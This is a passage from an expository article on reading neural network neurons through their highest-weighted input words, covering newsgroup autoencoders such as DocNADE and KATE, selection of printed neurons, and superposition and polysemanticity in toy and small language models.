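Lauly and colleagues had "less success" understanding neurons with tanh activations and neurons in DeepDocNADE, a version of the network that can have several hidden layers. They don't print any of those neurons' word lists or say how many neurons they examined, so we can't tell how large the difference was.

The less readable networks were good models of the documents. *Perplexity*, the usual measure, is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the words that occur. A model that assigned equal probability to each of 2,000 words would have a perplexity of 2,000. On 20 Newsgroups, DocNADE reached 896 and the best DeepDocNADE, with one hidden layer and tanh activations, reached 835. On a much larger collection of Reuters news stories, DocNADE reached 742 and a DeepDocNADE with three hidden layers reached 539. Part of the improvement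 may come from averaging DeepDocNADE's predictions over 256 word orders.

Lauly and colleagues conclude that the networks capture the statistics of documents even though their individual neurons don't correspond to concepts that people can easily interpret. Being unable to label a network's neurons is therefore only weak evidence that the network has learned badly.

### Glover's three lists

Glover read topics from a network with the same number of hidden neurons and the same vocabulary size, but trained as part of a *generative adversarial network*, a pair of networks that train against each other. In Glover's version, a generator turns random numbers into artificial documents, and an autoencoder learns to reproduce real documents accurately and artificial ones poorly. During training, the autoencoder receives each document with a random 40% of its inputs set to zero and tries to restore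 the original.

He printed lists for three "selected" neurons in the autoencoder's hidden layer, ranked by absolute weight:

| Label | Ten words, from the largest absolute weight down |
|---|---|
| Computing | *windows, pc, modem, scsi, quadra, floppy, xlib, vga, xterm, shipping* |
| Sports | *hockey, season, players, baseball, rangers, braves, leafs, sale, handgun, bike* |
| Religion | *christians, windows, atheists, waco, batf, christ, heart, arguments, bike, rangers* |

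In the computing list, nine of the ten words fit. SCSI was a standard for connecting disk drives and other devices, the Quadra was an Apple computer, VGA was a display standard, and Xlib and xterm belong to a windowing system for Unix. These words cover the subjects of several computer groups, so "computing" is about as specific as the label can be. The tenth word, *shipping*, may come from *misc.forsale*, one of the twenty groups, which carried advertisements. People selling a used modem there would mention the cost of shipping. The neuron might respond especially to computer equipment for sale, which the label "computing" wouldn't convey.

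Seven of the ten sports words fit, including three team names (the Leafs are Toronto's hockey team). The other three, *sale*, *handgun* and *bike*, suggest the newsgroups for advertisements, gun politics and motorcycles. They come last, so their weights are the smallest on the list, but we can't tell how much smaller because Glover doesn't print the weights.

Only *christians*, *atheists* and *christ* clearly fit the religion label. *Waco* and *batf* refer to the 1993 siege of a religious sect, the Branch Davidians, near Waco, Texas, which began when agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (BATF) raided the sect's compound. People discussed the siege as both a religious and a political matter. A posting from *talk.religion.misc*, in the copy on Hugging Face, disputes whether the followers of the sect's leader, David Koresh, were Christians. Including these two words brings the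 count to five. *Heart* and *arguments* could also appear in a religious debate, but they would fit many other subjects too.

The remaining three of the ten words on the religion list, *windows*, *bike* and *rangers*, also have large weights in one of the other two neurons. *Windows* is the first word on the computing list, and *bike* and *rangers* are on the sports list, where *rangers* is clearly a team. A reader could make a strained connection between *rangers* and Waco, because the Texas Rangers, a state police force, investigated the siege. If each list were a random draw from 2,000 words, we would expect about 0.15 shared words across the three pairs of lists.

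Because Glover ranks by absolute weight, we don't know whether these shared words raise or lower the religion neuron's output.

#### How many matches could chance produce?

A match between a label and a word list means more if random words would seldom match as well. Suppose, for illustration, that the 2,000-word vocabulary contains twenty themes of 60 words each, and that a neuron's ten top words are drawn at random. The chance that at least three of them come from one particular theme is about 0.27%. With twenty themes and fifty neurons, we would expect two or three neurons to have at least three top words from the same theme.

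Seven matching words would turn up in only about one random network in several hundred thousand, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the computing and sports lists. Chance could explain a religion list with only three matches, if Glover was free to choose it from fifty. Counting *waco* and *batf* gives the list five matches, which would occur in about one random network in two hundred. But counting looser connections like these also enlarges the theme, which makes chance matches more likely than this figure suggests.

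Glover concludes from the lists that the network learns "locally interpretable structure" even though its training doesn't require it. He also warns that the words strongly connected to a neuron generally don't belong to a single coherent topic, and gives *bike* and *rangers* in the religion list as his example. This warning matters more than the table for judging the method, because it is his only statement about the neurons whose lists he didn't print.

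### When every list begins with the same words

Chen and Zaki reported a more thorough failure with a plain autoencoder, which they trained on 20 Newsgroups with 20 hidden neurons, one for each group. The top three words in all 20 lists were *line*, *subject* and *organ*. They printed one neuron's full list: *line*, *subject*, *organ*, *articl*, *peopl*, *post*, *time*, *make*, *write*, *good*. The words are stemmed, so *organ* stands for *organization*.

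Six of these ten stems come from the format of Usenet messages: *line*, *subject*, *organ*, *articl*, *post* and *write*. scikit-learn's *Working With Text Data* shows the start of a raw posting, with the fields *From*, *Subject* and *Nntp-Posting-Host*. Other standard fields were *Organization* and *Lines*, which gave the length of the message. Newsreaders introduced quotations with wording such as "In article", followed by a message identifier, the earlier writer's name and "writes".

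Chen and Zaki suspect that the autoencoder learned an easy way to reconstruct its input, since getting the most common words right greatly reduces the total error. They cite Kumar and D'Haro, who similarly found that the most frequent words dominated every topic they extracted from an autoencoder.

If *line*, *subject* and *organ* occur in almost every posting, they act mostly as part of the bias, so the words at the top of the list are the least informative. Each neuron could still respond to its own topic through its smaller weights, but a list of ten words wouldn't show it.

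Header words can also help identify the newsgroup. scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* describes a four-group classifier whose most informative words include *edu*, *university*, *organization* and the names of frequent posters. Its F-score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.88 on complete test messages and 0.77 on test messages without headers, signatures or quotations. A neuron with *university* on its list may respond to a real difference in who posts to a group but have little to do with the group's subject.

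#### Making the neurons compete

To get more distinct neurons, Chen and Zaki added a competition to the training. Their network, KATE, uses tanh neurons, whose outputs can be positive or negative. For each training document, it goes through the following steps:

1. Compute the output of every hidden neuron.
2. Keep the k neurons with the strongest outputs, half of them positive and half negative. These are the winners.
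3. Add up the outputs of the positive losers, multiply the total by a constant α, and add the result to each positive winner.
4. Do the same for the negative neurons.
5. Set all the losers to zero, and reconstruct the document from the winners alone.

Chen and Zaki illustrate this with k = 2 and six neurons whose outputs are 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.6. The first neuron wins on the positive side, where the losers add up to 0.3, so its output becomes 0.8 + 0.3α. The last wins on the negative side, where the losers add up to −0.4, so its output becomes −0.6 − 0.4α. In their experiments α was 6.26, which would make these outputs about 2.68 and −3.10, well outside the range of tanh.

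With 20 hidden neurons, Chen and Zaki set k to 6, so only six neurons take part in reconstructing any one document. This encourages different neurons to specialise in different kinds of document. The other 14 neurons still receive some training, because their outputs contribute to those of the six winners through α. After training there is no competition, and each neuron's output is just the tanh of its weighted sum.

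The competition moved common words off the top of the lists. Chen and Zaki print three KATE neurons, under the names of the newsgroups they resemble:

| Newsgroup | Ten words with the strongest connections |
|---|---|
| *soc.religion.christian* | *god, christian, jesu, moral, rutger, bibl, exist, religion, apr, christ* |
| *sci.crypt* | *govern, articl, law, key, encrypt, clipper, chip, secur, case, distribut* |
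| *comp.os.ms-windows.misc* | *ca, system, univers, window, problem, card, file, driver, drive, scsi* |

The topics are easy to recognise, but some message formatting remains. *Rutger* and *apr*, both on the religion list, may come from message identifiers like the one quoted earlier, which contain a month and a Rutgers address. *Articl* probably comes from quotations, *distribut* from a header field called *Distribution*, and *univers* from the names of universities. *Ca* may be the ending of Canadian e-mail addresses.

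LDA, the topic model that Chen and Zaki used for comparison, produced a cleaner word list for the Christian group. But its list for the Windows group included *gun* alongside *drive*, *disk* and *scsi*, so unrelated words also turn up in lists from models that aren't neural networks.

A simpler method, the *k-sparse autoencoder*, also keeps only the strongest neurons but doesn't pass on the other neurons' outputs. It only partly solved the problem, since six of its 20 neurons still had *line*, *subject*, *organ* and *white* as their top four words.

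#### Measuring how distinct the neurons are

Chen and Zaki also measured similarity from the complete weight vectors, without relying on top words. For m neurons with weight vectors v₁ to v_m, they compute

MSCD = √[ 2/(m(m − 1)) × Σ cos²(vᵢ, vⱼ) ]

The sum runs over all m(m − 1)/2 pairs of neurons. The measure, called the mean squared cosine deviation, is 0 if every pair of vectors is perpendicular and 1 if every pair points in the same or opposite directions. For LDA, each topic's word probabilities replace the weights.

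| Model | 20 neurons or topics | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.976 | 0.722 | 0.319 |
| k-sparse autoencoder | 0.268 | 0.198 | 0.056 |
| LDA | 0.249 | 0.059 | 0.028 |
| KATE with α = 0 | 0.154 | 0.069 | 0.037 |
| KATE | 0.097 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

If every pair of neurons in the plain autoencoder had a cosine of 0.976, their weight vectors would be about 13 degrees apart. At KATE's 0.097, they would be about 84 degrees apart. The plain autoencoder's high cosine confirms that its neurons are similar in their weights as a whole, not only in the repeated words at the top of their lists.

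A cosine near 1 doesn't prove that two neurons respond to the same documents. Suppose two neurons have equal weights for a few very common words and unrelated weights for everything else. Their cosine then equals the common words' share of the squared weights. At a cosine of 0.976, the words that distinguish the neurons would have only 2.4% of the squared weights, but they could account for most of the variation between documents.

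A low MSCD isn't evidence that the neurons are meaningful either. Independent random weights for 2,000 words would give an MSCD of about 1/√2000, or 0.022. By this measure, an untrained network's neurons would therefore be more distinct than those of KATE with 20 neurons, and about as distinct as those of KATE with 128. The measure can detect neurons that duplicate one another, but someone still has to read the lists to see whether distinct neurons have recognisable topics.

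A classification test provides better evidence that KATE's neurons are useful. Chen and Zaki trained a simple classifier to identify a posting's newsgroup from the outputs of the hidden neurons. With 128 neurons, it was right 74.4% of the time for KATE and 8.4% for the plain autoencoder, where guessing would give about 5%. The error for the plain autoencoder oscillated during training, so part of its low score may come from the classifier. A *variational autoencoder*, which adds random noise to its hidden layer during training, reached 72.4%. Chen and Zaki don't print any word lists for it, so we don't know whether its neurons were as readable as KATE's.

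The KATE paper suggests thinking of its topics as "virtual" because KATE spreads each one over a group of neurons. A neuron with *god* and *jesu* on its list may be one of several that together represent Christianity.

### A network with all its neurons on display

*Interpreting and Visualizing Neural Networks for Text Processing* describes a network with five sigmoid neurons that learned to predict ratings from 1 to 10 using the words in film reviews. The dataset has 50,000 reviews. For each neuron, the article lists the 20 words with the largest positive weights, along with those weights.

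| First four words | Largest weight | 20th weight | The article's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| *worst, awful, waste, horrible* | 0.652 | 0.294 | Strongly negative |
| *sadly, mediocre, disappointing, certainly* | 0.227 | 0.160 | Moderately dissatisfied |
| *complain, ricky, delicious, likewise* | 0.296 | 0.216 | More positive |
| *planned, damn, alan rickman, pornographic* | 0.323 | 0.224 | Surprise |
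| *johnny depp, high hopes, downhill, roughly* | 0.279 | 0.194 | None |

The most recognisable themes in the film-review network's neurons concern how much the reviewer liked the film, which makes sense because the network had to predict the rating. None of these neurons represents a genre, such as comedy or suspense. The training task determines which distinctions are useful, as it did in Hinton's network, which had no neuron for sex.

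Even the descriptions in the table are loose, and the article concludes that giving each neuron an abstract topic label is difficult. Further down, the "more positive" list includes *brilliantly* and *fantastically*, but also *cloth*, *factory* and *eisenstein*. Some of these unrelated words probably appear because the vocabulary includes every word or phrase that occurs at least ten times. The newsgroup studies used smaller vocabularies that excluded such rare words.

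Unlike most published lists, these include the weights. For the strongly negative neuron, the 20th weight is 45% of the first. For the other four, it is between 69% and 73%, so their weights fall off slowly and many unlisted words may have weights almost as large. The strongly negative neuron has both the clearest theme and the most concentrated weights, but five neurons are too few to establish a rule.

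### Choosing which neurons to print

The studies differ greatly in how much of each network they show:

| Study | Neurons in the layer | Neurons printed | Inputs printed per neuron | How the authors chose the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 6 | 6 | 24 of 24 | All |
| Lauly and colleagues | 50 | 4 | 10 of 2,000 | Not stated |
| Glover | 50 | 3 | 10 of 2,000 | "Selected", without a criterion |
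| Chen and Zaki, KATE | 20 | 3 | 10 of 2,000 | "Some topics", without a criterion |
| *Interpreting and Visualizing Neural Networks for Text Processing* | 5 | 5 | 20 | All |

In the three studies that print only some neurons, every printed neuron has a topic label. In the two that print all of them, Hinton named three of six, and the film-review article assigned no firm topic to any of its five. Selection would produce this difference, since authors who want to show that a network has learned topics will choose neurons with clear topics. The networks also had different tasks and sizes, which could also explain the difference.

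How much we can infer about the whole layer depends greatly on how the neurons were chosen. Suppose Lauly and colleagues had drawn their four neurons at random from the 50, and all four were readable. The chance of this would be less than 5% if only 24 of the 50 were readable, so we could be fairly confident that at least half were. If they instead looked through all 50 and printed the four clearest, the same table would show only that four neurons, or 8% of the layer, were readable.

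A table of selected neurons can therefore establish that readable neurons exist. For example, the weights of DocNADE's space neuron are very unlikely to match that topic by coincidence. To estimate how common such neurons are, an author would have to print the word lists for the whole layer or a random sample, and state in advance what counts as readable. Chen and Zaki come closest to this for a newsgroup network when they report that the same three words led all 20 of the plain autoencoder's lists. They give no such count for KATE. They say that its 20 topics are distinct and capture the meaning of the text "very well", but readers can check only three of them.

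## Why some neurons have no single topic

A list of top words can mix topics even if the reader ranks the words correctly and the network does its task well. Glover's religion neuron, with *windows* and *bike* on its list, may be an example. Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things and *monosemantic* if it responds to only one. To find out why polysemantic neurons form, they have trained very small networks on artificial data, where they know every property, or *feature*, of the input in advance. In a newsgroup posting, a feature could be a topic or a single word.

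### Rotation

If a hidden layer has no activation function, each neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. The layer computes Wx, and the output layer multiplies the result by a second matrix V. Rotating the hidden layer's outputs by a matrix R and undoing the rotation in the output layer changes W to RW and V to VR⁻¹. The network's output stays the same for every document, because VR⁻¹RWx = VWx. But the hidden neurons now have different weights, and so different highest-weight words.

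The table shows a "god" neuron and a "modem" neuron before and after a rotation of 45 degrees. The weights of rotated neuron 1 are the difference between the two neurons' weights (god minus modem) divided by √2, and those of rotated neuron 2 are the sum divided by √2.

| Word | God neuron | Modem neuron | Rotated neuron 1 | Rotated neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *god* | 1.0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
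| *christ* | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| *modem* | 0 | 1.0 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| *floppy* | 0 | 0.8 | −0.57 | 0.57 |

In both rotated neurons, *god* and *modem* tie for the largest absolute weight, followed by *christ* and *floppy*. The layer has still lost no information. A posting with *god* and *christ* gives outputs of 1.8 and 0 in the original layer, and 1.27 and 1.27 in the rotated one. The output layer can recover the 1.8 by adding the two rotated outputs and dividing by √2, and the 0 by subtracting them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same rotation in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to show that neurons can look mixed only because of the choice of coordinates. The two topics still have perpendicular directions, but these no longer line up with single neurons.

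Training such a layer doesn't favor the readable version. Hinton's method of shrinking every weight wouldn't help either, because a rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) likewise conclude in *Toy Models of Superposition* that there is no reason to expect any one of those numbers to have its own meaning.

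An activation function removes this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately. For a posting with *modem* and *floppy*, the rotated neurons' sums are −1.27 and 1.27, which ReLU turns into 0 and 1.27. Undoing the rotation then gives 0.9 for religion and 0.9 for computing, instead of the correct 0 and 1.8. Sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU also distort a rotated layer. Activation functions still allow some changes, such as reordering the neurons or reversing the sign of a tanh neuron, but these don't mix topics. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of a small network, many of its neurons came to represent one feature each.

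#### Tanh neurons near zero

Rotating a layer changes the network's output only where the activation function's graph bends. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so at a sum of 0.3 its value is 0.291. If a layer of tanh neurons mostly has small sums, rotating it barely changes the output, and little in training favors lining up topics with neurons. This might be why Lauly's group found tanh neurons harder to read than sigmoid ones, but the explanation is untested.

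It also needs an extra step, because sigmoid is tanh rescaled and shifted: sigmoid(x) = ½ + ½ tanh(x/2). Sigmoid is therefore also nearly straight around zero, over a range twice as wide. The difference would have to come from where the sums fall. A tanh neuron outputs zero when its sum is zero, in the middle of the straight part. A sigmoid neuron outputs almost nothing only when its sum is around −3 or lower, where the curve bends. A sigmoid neuron that is off for most documents would therefore usually be in the curved region, while a tanh neuron that is off would be in the straight part.

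Elhage and colleagues saw something similar with ReLU. When they gave their hidden neurons a bias, training made all the biases positive. This kept the sums above zero, where ReLU is a straight line.

Chen and Zaki's readable tanh neurons show that tanh alone doesn't make a layer unreadable. But they trained those neurons in a competition that sets individual losing neurons to zero. Setting them to zero would break a rotated layer even if tanh were linear, so the result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't confirm it. Recording the weighted sums of ordinary tanh neurons on real documents would be a better test.

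### More topics than neurons

Rotation can mix topics even in a layer with enough neurons for each topic to have its own. If there are more topics than neurons, the network must either leave out some topics or have topics share neurons. In *superposition*, a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it with artificial inputs in which each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The higher S is, the *sparser* the features are. The network has to squeeze n features into m hidden neurons, where m is smaller than n, and then restore them:

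h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the network uses the same weights to store features and to read them out. Mistakes on more important features count more toward the training error.

Without the ReLU at the output, the network does best by keeping the m most important features, where m is the number of hidden neurons, and dropping the rest. With the ReLU, the number of features it keeps depends on their sparsity, or how often they are absent. A network with five features and two hidden neurons keeps only two features if they are nearly always present. If each feature is absent 80% of the time, it keeps four, arranged in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

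#### Three topics in two neurons

Shi and colleagues work through an example with three features in two neurons, where the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. Suppose the features are religion, with weights of 1 and 0 in the two neurons; computing, with weights of −0.5 and 0.87; and sport, with weights of −0.5 and −0.87. The bias is zero.

| Topics in the document | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Religion, restored | Computing, restored | Sport, restored |
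|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sport | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Religion and computing | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network restores each topic perfectly when it occurs alone. For the religious document, the sums at the output are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU removes the two negative values. When two topics occur together, the network outputs both at half strength. When all three occur, the hidden neurons have the same values as for a document with no topic, so no method of reading them could tell the two documents apart.

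Ranking input words by positive weight would wrongly make both neurons look monosemantic, because neuron 1's list would start with religious words and neuron 2's with computing words. Sports words would be at the top of neither list, though the network stores sport just as well as the other two topics. Ranking neuron 2's words by absolute weight would reveal the sports words, mixed with the computing words.

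Sparsity matters because sharing neurons causes errors only when topics appear together. Suppose each of three topics is present, with a value of 1, in 5% of documents, independently of the others. Two or more then appear together in about 0.7% of documents, and the average squared error from sharing is 0.0039. If the network instead gave two topics a neuron each and always guessed the average for the third, the error would be 0.0475, twelve times as large. If each topic were present in half the documents, sharing would have an error of 0.56, while guessing the average for the third topic would have an error of 0.25.

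#### When the neurons have an activation function

The hidden layer in these networks is linear, so we could also rotate it and change its word lists. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden neurons, where reading individual neurons makes more sense. This version had five neurons and ten features of decreasing importance. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and showed the one with the lowest error.

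| Chance that a feature is present | How the best network uses its five neurons |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Each neuron represents one feature |
| 20% to 50% | Three neurons represent one feature each, and two neurons share three more features |
| 15% | Two neurons represent one feature each, and three are polysemantic |
| 12% | One neuron represents one feature, and four are polysemantic |
| 5% to 8% | All five are polysemantic and together represent eight features |
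| 4% or less | Each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons |

The same network can thus contain both readable and mixed neurons, and the readable ones represent the most important features. This fits the newsgroup studies, where some neurons had excellent lists and others apparently didn't. The experiment's sparsity thresholds don't carry over to a network trained on postings, because the experiment used independent features and had twice as many of them as neurons. Under those conditions, a feature as sparse as a newsgroup, which supplies about 5% of the postings, would be sparse enough to make every neuron polysemantic.

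#### Capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain which features have to share. They define a feature's *capacity* as the fraction of a dimension that the network devotes to it:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ lists feature i's weights in all the neurons, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the three-topic example, each topic has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of neurons, which is the largest total possible.

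Training in effect allocates this limited capacity where it reduces the error most. Scherlis and colleagues solve the problem exactly for a small network with quadratic neurons, in which feature i has importance vᵢ. A feature gets a full dimension if its importance exceeds some threshold λ, and none if its importance is below 2λ/(k − 1). Between these two values, it shares a dimension with other features. Here k is the *kurtosis* of the features, which is high if they are usually near zero and occasionally very large.

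A feature that is zero in 95% of inputs, and otherwise equally likely to be a fixed positive or negative value, has a kurtosis of 20. At that kurtosis, features share dimensions if their importance is between about 0.11λ and λ. If the kurtosis is 3 or less, no features share, and each gets either a full dimension or nothing. For word lists, this suggests that a network's major topics are the most likely to have clean neurons, and that the mixed neurons contain the less important topics.

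### Mixing by chance

A neuron may represent more than one feature even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows that random starting weights can cause the same neuron to represent two features, and that training can then strengthen the overlap.

*Incidental polysemanticity* explains the mechanism with an autoencoder trained with a penalty on the absolute size of its hidden activations. The penalty pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, while the benefit of representing a feature pushes large weights up more than small ones. The neuron that starts with the largest weight for a feature therefore tends to end up representing it, and the feature's other weights shrink to zero.

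With m neurons, two features have a 1/m chance of starting with the same winning neuron. In half of these collisions, the weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and at least one has to leave the neuron. In the other half, the weights have opposite signs and the ReLU at the output can separate the features, so both stay. Since n features make about n²/2 pairs, we should expect roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons.

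Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed with this formula. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons for the smallest layer and about 4 for the largest, which has 16 neurons for every feature. For 20 topics and 50 neurons, it gives 2.

The estimate is probably too high for text. Each input in these experiments contained exactly one feature, so two features with opposite signs never cancelled. When a posting combines two topics that share a neuron with opposite signs, the network loses some information about both, so training is more likely to separate them.

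Changing how a network is initialized can also make mixing less common. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that small networks initialized with negative biases had neurons about as monosemantic as those trained with the best activation penalty, and had similar error. Too weak a penalty left more neurons polysemantic, and too strong a penalty hurt performance.

### Topics spread over several neurons

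If each topic uses a pair of neurons, four neurons can represent six topics:

| Neuron | Topics on its word list |
|---|---|
| A | Religion, computing, sport |
| B | Religion, space, guns |
| C | Computing, space, medicine |
| D | Sport, guns, medicine |

Every list in the table mixes three topics, so a reader who looks at one neuron at a time would find no single topic to label it with. But any two lists share exactly one topic. For example, the lists for neurons A and B both contain religious words. Fifty neurons make 1,225 pairs, so a code that uses a pair of neurons for each topic could represent far more topics than there are neurons. Such a code fails if documents cover too many topics at once. A posting about religion and medicine activates the same four neurons as one about computing and guns.

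Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found codes of this kind in trained networks. Their networks learn logical formulas from inputs that are 0 or 1, as in a simple bag of words. To check whether inputs 3 and 6 are both 1, for example, a network can give both inputs positive weights in neurons 4 and 10. Each neuron then computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is positive only if both inputs are 1. Other pairs of inputs use other sets of neurons, and the sets overlap, so the neurons are polysemantic.

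Adler and colleagues could read these codes from the signs of the weights, without recording any activations, and reconstruct what several small networks compute. The patterns were much more common than in random weights. As the formulas got longer, the network could no longer fit separate codes, and its accuracy broke down.

This is encouraging for reading weights, because the weights contained the whole answer once the researchers looked at several neurons together. But the researchers also knew which kinds of formula to look for, and nobody has a comparable description of a newsgroup. *Bike* and *rangers*, which both belong to recreational groups, appear together on two of Glover's three lists. They could be part of a code, but this is far too little evidence to tell.

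### Large weights without a function

Sharing neurons also affects the weights between features. In the three-topic example, multiplying the storage weights by the readout weights gives the effective weight from each topic to each restored topic. Researchers call these products *virtual weights*. Religion has the correct weight of 1 to itself, but also a weight of −0.5 to both computing and sport. These negative weights serve no purpose in the network and arise only because three directions can't all be perpendicular in a two-neuron layer.

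Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study such by-products, which they call *interference weights*. They trained two copies of a small network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated network, interference weights were as large as many useful ones, so ignoring small weights would not have removed them. The researchers ask readers to treat these results as preliminary and low-confidence.

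Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, then found interference weights in a network trained on real text and code. The network is a small *transformer*, the type behind current language models, and it predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word). Its 4,096 possible tokens have to pass through a layer of only 256 numbers. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

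Turner and colleagues measured a weight's usefulness by removing it and recording how the model's error changed. Useful and harmful weights occurred at every size. They also estimated how much each weight changes the model's predictions. Deleting the 70% of virtual weights with the least estimated effect raised the error by only about 0.01, from around 3.3. Deleting the smallest weights instead did much more damage.

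In one of their examples, they trained a substitute layer of 4,096 units to get units that are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. One unit responds strongly only to the token for a new line. A list of its highest-weight inputs would not reveal this, because that token has one of many weak positive weights, and the largest positive weights belong to positions in the text. The position weights don't help explain the unit's response, because another path through the model almost exactly offsets them. The response depends instead on a signal from earlier tokens and on strong negative weights that stop other blank characters from activating the unit, which the list would also miss.

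Large weights sometimes match a unit's topic. For example, a unit for Chinese text had its largest output weights on pieces of Chinese characters and on the full stop used in East Asian writing.

This kind of interference requires a narrow layer between the two things a weight connects. It applies to networks that first convert words into shorter lists of numbers, as language models do. The newsgroup networks do not have this problem, because each word has its own directly trained weight to each first-layer neuron, and training can change that weight without changing any other. Their input weights may still be unreliable for the reasons given earlier, such as rare words.

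### Training for readable weights

Another approach is to give each neuron so few nonzero weights that a reader can look at all of them. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

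The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or *circuit*, that could do it while the rest stayed fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely harmed performance on that task.

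The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One of its neurons is positive for both single and double quotation marks, so it detects that a quotation has begun. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it distinguishes the two. With so few weights, a reader can easily check the signs.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as dense models of similar ability. Making a model sparser without making it larger reduces its ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that weight-sparse models will probably never match the best dense ones. The team also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in these models, some concepts remained spread over several neurons that also had other functions, especially in the more complex tasks.

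*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. But an explanation of a network based on a few weights can still be wrong. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori in which circuits from weight-sparse models were small and readable but sometimes didn't match what the model computed.

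### Three neurons with the same confusing list

If a reader can't find a theme in a neuron's ten highest-weight input words, the neuron might have several topics. In that case, the words should fall into groups that each make sense separately, and a label like "computing and sport" could be accurate.

The neuron might also respond to one property that people have no name for, or don't think of as a topic. For example, a neuron that separates postings by university users from other postings might have *caltech*, *rutgers* and several surnames on its list. These words look unrelated, but they all help identify university users. Elhage and colleagues avoid defining a feature as something people understand, because a network could learn a useful property that nobody has recognised yet.

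A word with several meanings can make such a neuron look mixed. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), some apparent mixing in language models comes from different senses of the same word. A bag of words can't separate these senses, so a neuron that responds to computing and has a large weight for *drive* will also respond to somebody's drive through the mountains.

Finally, the neuron might have no stable role. In a rotated linear layer, the network as a whole represents religion and computing, but what any one neuron represents depends on the random starting weights. Giving the neuron two labels would be wrong, since another training run could divide the same topics among the neurons differently.

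Retraining the network from several random starts would help tell these neurons apart. If the religious and computing words reappear on separate lists, the original neuron probably combined two topics. If the same odd collection of words recurs, it probably reflects one real property of the documents. If neither happens, the neuron may have had no stable role. The test isn't conclusive, because superposition can produce the same combination repeatedly if the same topics have to share a neuron each time.

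### From toy models to text

Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear" what their results imply for real networks. The largest difference is probably that their main experiments use features that occur independently, while words and topics in text do not.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, examined this difference using a small network that had to compress bags of words from internet text, with each word as a feature. With independent features, overlap between directions is only a source of error. With real text, the network gave similar directions to words that occur together, so the presence of one supported the others. Words that share a neuron may therefore be related, and a list that looks like a topic can form even when the network is short of neurons. *Waco* and *batf* could have reached Glover's religion list in this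 way, because they appeared in the same postings as *christians*.

The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) also cites some evidence from full-sized language models. In experiments by Gurnee and others, early layers represented many features in superposition, while middle layers had some neurons dedicated to a single high-level feature. Reading neurons from their input words would be most natural in the early layers, because they are closest to the words.

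Whether the newsgroup networks have more features than neurons depends on what we count as a feature. If the features are the twenty newsgroups, Glover's 50 neurons are more than enough, and any mixing must have a cause other than a shortage of neurons, such as chance. If the features are the 2,000 words, there are 40 for every neuron, so neurons have to respond to more than one. By that definition, even DocNADE's space neuron is polysemantic, since it responds to *shuttle*, *lunar* and *satellite*, and we say it has a single topic only because those words are related.

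## How reliably people judge word lists

In the studies of trained networks, the people who trained a network usually named its neurons themselves, and nobody checked whether others would have chosen the same names. Topic-model researchers have tested this kind of judgement on groups of people since 2009, so nearly all the experiments below used word lists from topic models, not from neurons.

Much of the evidence from LDA topics should also apply to neurons' word lists, because a judge sees only words and usually can't tell which kind of model they came from. But a neuron's list, unlike an LDA topic's, can contain words with negative weights, and it may include more rare words that judges don't know.

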